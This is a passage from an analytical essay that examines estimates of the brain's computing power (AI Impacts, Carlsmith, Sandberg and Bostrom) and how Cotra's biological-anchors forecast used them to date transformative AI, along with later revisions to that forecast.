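Starting from 1 instead of 0.16 gives 1.82 spikes a second. Recordings from the visual systems of cats and macaques show much higher rates, 3 to 18 a second, but electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which may be 90% of the total. Dividing the recorded rates by ten to correct for this gives 0.3–1.8. AI Impacts calls both lines of reasoning relatively weak and settles on 0.1 to 2. Multiplying this range by the range for the number of synapses gives 0.18–6.4×10^14 TEPS.

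Neither end of the range fits the evidence especially well. The low end uses a firing rate about a third of the 0.29 per second that AI Impacts calculated for the whole brain. The high end counts the same evidence twice. Outside the neocortex, the brain consumes a lot of energy for its size. Either more synapses or faster firing there could explain this, but AI Impacts allows for both in full. With 3.2×10^14 synapses firing once a second, or 1.8×10^14 firing 1.82 times a second, the maximum is about 3×10^14 TEPS, half the published figure.

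The calculation also assumes that synapses are active as often as the average neuron fires. That holds only if fast-firing neurons have about as many synapses as slow ones. Synapse counts range from a handful in the small cells of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which make up most of the brain's neurons, to as many as 200,000 in the cerebellum's Purkinje cells.

### From TEPS to FLOP/s

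AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* bases the conversion on the top eight supercomputers on the Graph 500 list, using their FLOP/s from the Top 500, the standard ranking by arithmetic speed. Several had used only some of their processor cores for the graph test (China's Tianhe-2 used 6%), so AI Impacts scaled their FLOP/s down to match. The machines achieved about 1 to 2 GTEPS (billion TEPS) per TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s), with a median of 1.9 and a mean of 1.7.

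AI Impacts cites the mean in the text of the compilation but divides by the median in the footnote:

18,000 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 ≈ 9,500 TFLOP/s, or 0.95×10^16 FLOP/s

640,000 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 ≈ 337,000 TFLOP/s, or 33.7×10^16 FLOP/s

AI Impacts rounds the first result down to 0.9. Dividing by 1.7 instead would give 1.1–37.6×10^16, which is about 12% higher, a negligible difference compared with the other uncertainties.

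The eight machines agree closely, but they were not eight separate tests, because one IBM design, the Blue Gene/Q, dominated the top of the list. The ratio also depends on software. Two of the Blue Gene/Q machines, Sequoia and Mira, scored lower in June 2012 than they did later, and AI Impacts suggests that people may have learned to program the benchmark better. Picking machines for their high TEPS probably also biases the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s upwards, which biases the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s downwards. A Kepler graphics chip achieved about 1 GTEPS per TFLOP/s, and using that ratio would nearly double the estimate.

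### What the conversion assumes

AI Impacts assumes that following one edge of a graph is enough to represent one spike arriving at one synapse. A spike could carry more information if its exact timing matters, but doubling the number of possible firing times adds only one bit per spike. One of the researchers expected timing to change the result by less than a factor of two. That seems reasonable, because a spike that can fall in any of 1,000 time slots carries about 10 bits, while identifying one point in the largest benchmark graph takes 41 bits.

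The count also leaves out signals that travel inside neurons or reach them by other means, such as hormones. AI Impacts therefore describes its TEPS figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and firing. A program that did the brain's tasks differently might need less communication.

The last assumption, that a brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a supercomputer, matters far more than either of these. AI Impacts says it has not investigated this. At 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOP/s, a supercomputer could do about 530 floating point operations in the time it took to follow one edge, so the conversion in effect allows 530 operations for each signal at a synapse. Following an edge does not require that many operations. The number is high because designers had made arithmetic very fast and communication had not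 kept up. The converted figure is therefore a fair guide to how big a supercomputer of that period would have to be to match the brain's communication, but it is poor evidence of how much arithmetic the brain's work requires.

Carlsmith's direct estimate allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike at a synapse. Even at 100 FLOP per signal, AI Impacts' signal count converts to only 1.8×10^15 to 6.4×10^16 FLOP/s.

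The published range of 0.9–33.7×10^16 is narrow by the compilation's standards, with a top only 36 times its bottom. Nearly all of that width comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20, and the rest comes from the synapse count. The conversion adds no width because AI Impacts used a single ratio of 530 operations per signal. Changing that ratio to 1 would lower both ends by a factor of 530, far more than the factor of 36 between them, and would move the whole range from above Drexler's 10^15 to below it.

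## How forecasters used the figures

AI Impacts used its range to estimate prices before using it to estimate dates. Its page on hardware costs used a 2015 price of $3×10^-9 for each FLOP/s of capacity, or about $7×10^-14 an hour over a machine's five-year life. At the low end of the older range, 10^13.5 FLOP/s, a brain-equivalent machine would cost $2 an hour, much less than a human worker. At the high end, 10^25 FLOP/s, it would cost $700 billion an hour, and a week's use would cost more than the world produces in a year.

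If computing prices fell tenfold every four years, the rate on the 2015 page, the $700 billion machine would be affordable, at $100 an hour, by the mid-2050s. By 2017, AI Impacts thought prices were falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, which would delay that to between about 2110 and 2170.

### The 2017 forecast

The 2017 forecast mainly used the narrower TEPS-based range, about 1–34×10^16 FLOP/s. AI Impacts valued a person's time at very roughly $100 an hour, which comes to $2.6 million over three years if every hour of the day counts. To compete with a person, hardware at that price has to match the brain, so it must provide 0.4–13×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar (H). Cheap hardware in 2017 provided around 0.3–30×10^9 (C). If performance per dollar grows by a factor of R each year, the wait in years is:

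T = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log R

AI Impacts put R between 1.16 and 1.78. With R at 1.16, the most favourable values of H and C give −14 years, meaning that hardware reached the human level 14 years earlier, and the least favourable give 41 years. Using whole probability distributions instead of end points narrowed the range to −14 to 22 years. A much broader set of brain estimates gave −31 to 99 years. After weighting the two sets 60 to 40, AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

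AI Impacts cautiously inferred from the figures that if hardware mattered far more than software, human-level AI should arrive within several decades or should have arrived already. The group took this as some evidence that hardware was not so dominant.

The 30% figure depends heavily on the conversion from TEPS, which in effect allows 530 operations per signal at a synapse. Allowing one operation per signal would lower the highest value of H to about 2.5×10^8 FLOP/s per dollar. Even the lowest figure for 2017 hardware, 3×10^8, is above that, so on the narrower estimates human-level hardware would certainly have existed already.

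### What Carlsmith took from AI Impacts

In his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thanks AI Impacts for sharing unpublished research on brain-computer equivalence, and Grace for her comments. He refers readers to the group's list of hardware-based forecasts. He also recommends its framework for considering hardware and software together, in which curves connect combinations that perform equally well. For example, a computer with better hardware than the brain could match it with worse software.

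His source list includes seven AI Impacts pages, one of them the compilation. He seems to have used the compilation only for the TEPS conversion, since the passage he quotes gives the same ratio of 1.7 as the compilation's text. He reports a result of roughly 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but says he hasn't vetted it and doesn't put much weight on it.

For other people's estimates, Carlsmith went directly to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey and a 2012 review by Martins, then added what he found himself. He noticed the arithmetic error in Sandberg and Bostrom's total for a spiking network, and he suspected strong selection effects in who attended their workshop. He lists both Thagard's and Tuszynski's estimates as 10^21, apparently by mistake, since their own calculations give 10^23 and 10^28. His conclusions don't depend on either estimate, but as a result his review doesn't show where the top of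 AI Impacts' range comes from.

### How much would be enough?

Carlsmith partly accepts the objection that measuring a brain in FLOP/s is meaningless. In a brain, ion channels open and close many more times each second than spikes cross synapses, and it is unclear which of these events to count as "operations". But he compares the brain to a steel bridge. There is no clear answer to how many bricks the bridge is "equivalent" to, yet a builder can still ask how many bricks would be enough to build a brick bridge across the same river.

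This reply answers the objection but makes the resulting number less informative, because if a given amount of computing power is enough, half as much might be too. Carlsmith also assumes without argument that a sufficiently powerful ordinary computer can do everything the brain does.

He consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. As Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains, a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry that makes Sandberg and Bostrom's finer levels so expensive. Two calculations give the main range:

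10^13–10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second × 1–100 FLOP each = 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s

10^11 neurons × 100–1,000,000 FLOP/s each = 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to model the effect of each spike on the neuron that receives it, and to model whether each neuron fires. He thinks learning probably needs no more than a similar amount. He expects the brain's other signals, such as hormones, to add little, because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common.

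The two ranges match partly because of how Carlsmith chose them. He started with one operation per spike, then allowed for up to a hundred times more, and he says that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent". Neuroscientists have no good way to check these values. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

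The most important choice is to count operations only when a spike arrives, rather than every millisecond as Sandberg and Bostrom did. Updating all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update.

Other evidence supports much higher and much lower figures. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and the network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, simulating 10^11 neurons would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because the network predicts voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller one might be adequate.

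Carlsmith also uses an analogy to show how counting synapses could overestimate the brain's requirements. He imagines estimating the power of a V100 chip without understanding how it works. The chip has 2×10^10 transistors and its clock ticks 10^9 times a second, so allowing one operation per transistor per tick gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip actually performs about 10^14. Overall, he finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

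### Carlsmith's odds

Carlsmith bases his upper bound on the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which limits a 20-watt brain to 7×10^21 erasures per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace each operation, then 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. A computer working with 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits per operation, which lowers the figure to about 10^21.

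Physics doesn't guarantee the first of those assumptions, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing anything. Carlsmith is more persuaded by the argument that the brain is far too inefficient to take advantage of this possibility. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

He also compared the brain's communication speed with that of a V100, a different computer from those AI Impacts used. On rough figures from Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the V100 moves data 10 to 300 times as fast as the brain. If the brain compares no better with the V100 in computing power, it performs at most 10^14 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the lowest figure AI Impacts got from supercomputers. Such a large gap is a good reason to distrust both results.

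Carlsmith gives his most detailed probabilities for models in which every neuron and synapse has a counterpart that plays roughly the same role.

| FLOP/s needed to run the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

The table gives a 45% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for this kind of model. A program that doesn't have to copy every neuron might need less. This fits Carlsmith's broader conclusion that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Both are personal judgements, but they indicate which parts of the range are more likely, which AI Impacts' compilation does not. Nearly half of its sixteen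 orders of magnitude lie above 10^21 FLOP/s, where Carlsmith thinks the answer is unlikely to be.

### From running a brain to training an AI

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used the brain's computing power to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train "transformative" AI, which she expected could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Training an AI system means running it many times while adjusting its parameters, the numbers it learns.

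Cotra's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traces this figure to Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith says that her investigation draws on his analysis. Cotra dated her draft July 2020, two months before Carlsmith published his report, so she must have worked from an earlier version.

Cotra links to AI Impacts' work on whether technologies tend to advance in sudden jumps, and she may also have used its estimate of neurons' firing rate indirectly. She cites "Joe's report" for the claim that each synapse is active roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. The published version of that report, by Joe Carlsmith, gives a range of 0.1 to 1. AI Impacts' best guess is 0.1 to 2, and Carlsmith's source list includes the page it comes from, so his draft may well have used AI Impacts' number. If so, AI Impacts influenced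 Cotra's work through its own research on neurons rather than its collection of other people's estimates.

Cotra compared training with several biological processes, which she called anchors. For the anchors she trusted most, she assumed that a transformative system would be a neural network broadly like those of 2020:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the system performs per second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience in one data point, and P is the number of parameters. The system needs K × P^α data points, with K and α estimated from existing systems. Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient than the brain. She set P at about a thirtieth of F.

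Because P rises with F, the brain figure enters the calculation twice. Cotra estimates that raising it tenfold increases the computation needed for training about a hundredfold. Her other anchors are less sensitive to the brain figure.

| Anchor | Median training cost (FLOP) | Effect of a tenfold higher brain figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 10 times |
| Neural network, short data points | 10^31 | about 100 times |
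| Human genome | 3×10^33 | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium data points | 3×10^34 | about 100 times |
| Neural network, long data points | 10^38 | about 100 times |
| Evolution | 10^41 | none directly |

The genome anchor sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in human DNA, so only F changes. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all animals' brains since the first neurons, assuming the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a tiny worm.

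### A lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor shows most simply what the compilation's range would do to a forecast. Cotra supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Based on the compilation's lowest and highest figures, the brain performs between 10^21 and 10^37 FLOP over a human lifetime. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. A human lifetime would therefore involve between one hundredth and 100 trillion times as much computation as training AlphaStar.

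Cotra didn't expect AI to learn as efficiently as a child. The language model GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and neither had become transformative. She therefore multiplied by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, which gives the 10^27 in the table. The same adjustment would turn the compilation's range into 10^24 to 10^40. The low end is only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, and the high end is close to her estimate for the whole of evolution.

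She then ruled out training requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computing were enough, some company would already have paid for it and profited enormously. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28. The argument is about how efficiently people can train AI, so it is little evidence about the brain. The brain might need only 10^12 FLOP/s even if nobody knows how to train a machine nearly as efficiently as a child learns.

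### How the forecast fared

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the change did not include a new estimate of the brain's computing power. They were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a better chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI.

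By February 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers train an equally good system with less computing. She relied largely on one study of image classifiers and expected gains of about 30% a year, but later data put them at about 200%. Together with growth in computing itself, these gains increased the effective computing available for training 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold she had expected. When John Crox put the newer numbers into a successor to Cotra's model, the forecast moved to 2030.

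Astral Codex Ten doesn't test the 10^15 figure. A fairly large error in it would move a forecast by only a few years, because training budgets grow quickly. At 3.6-fold growth a year, effective computing rises a hundredfold in 3.6 years, so a tenfold error in the brain figure moves Cotra's neural network anchors by 3.6 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it moves them by 1.9 years. The same error would have moved Grace's 2015 calculation, which used only the price of hardware, by about four years.

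Larger errors still matter. If growth stayed constant, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 would spread the dates from these anchors over about 14 years at the slower rate and 8 years at the faster one. The compilation's full range would spread them over 58 years at the slower rate and 31 years at the faster one.
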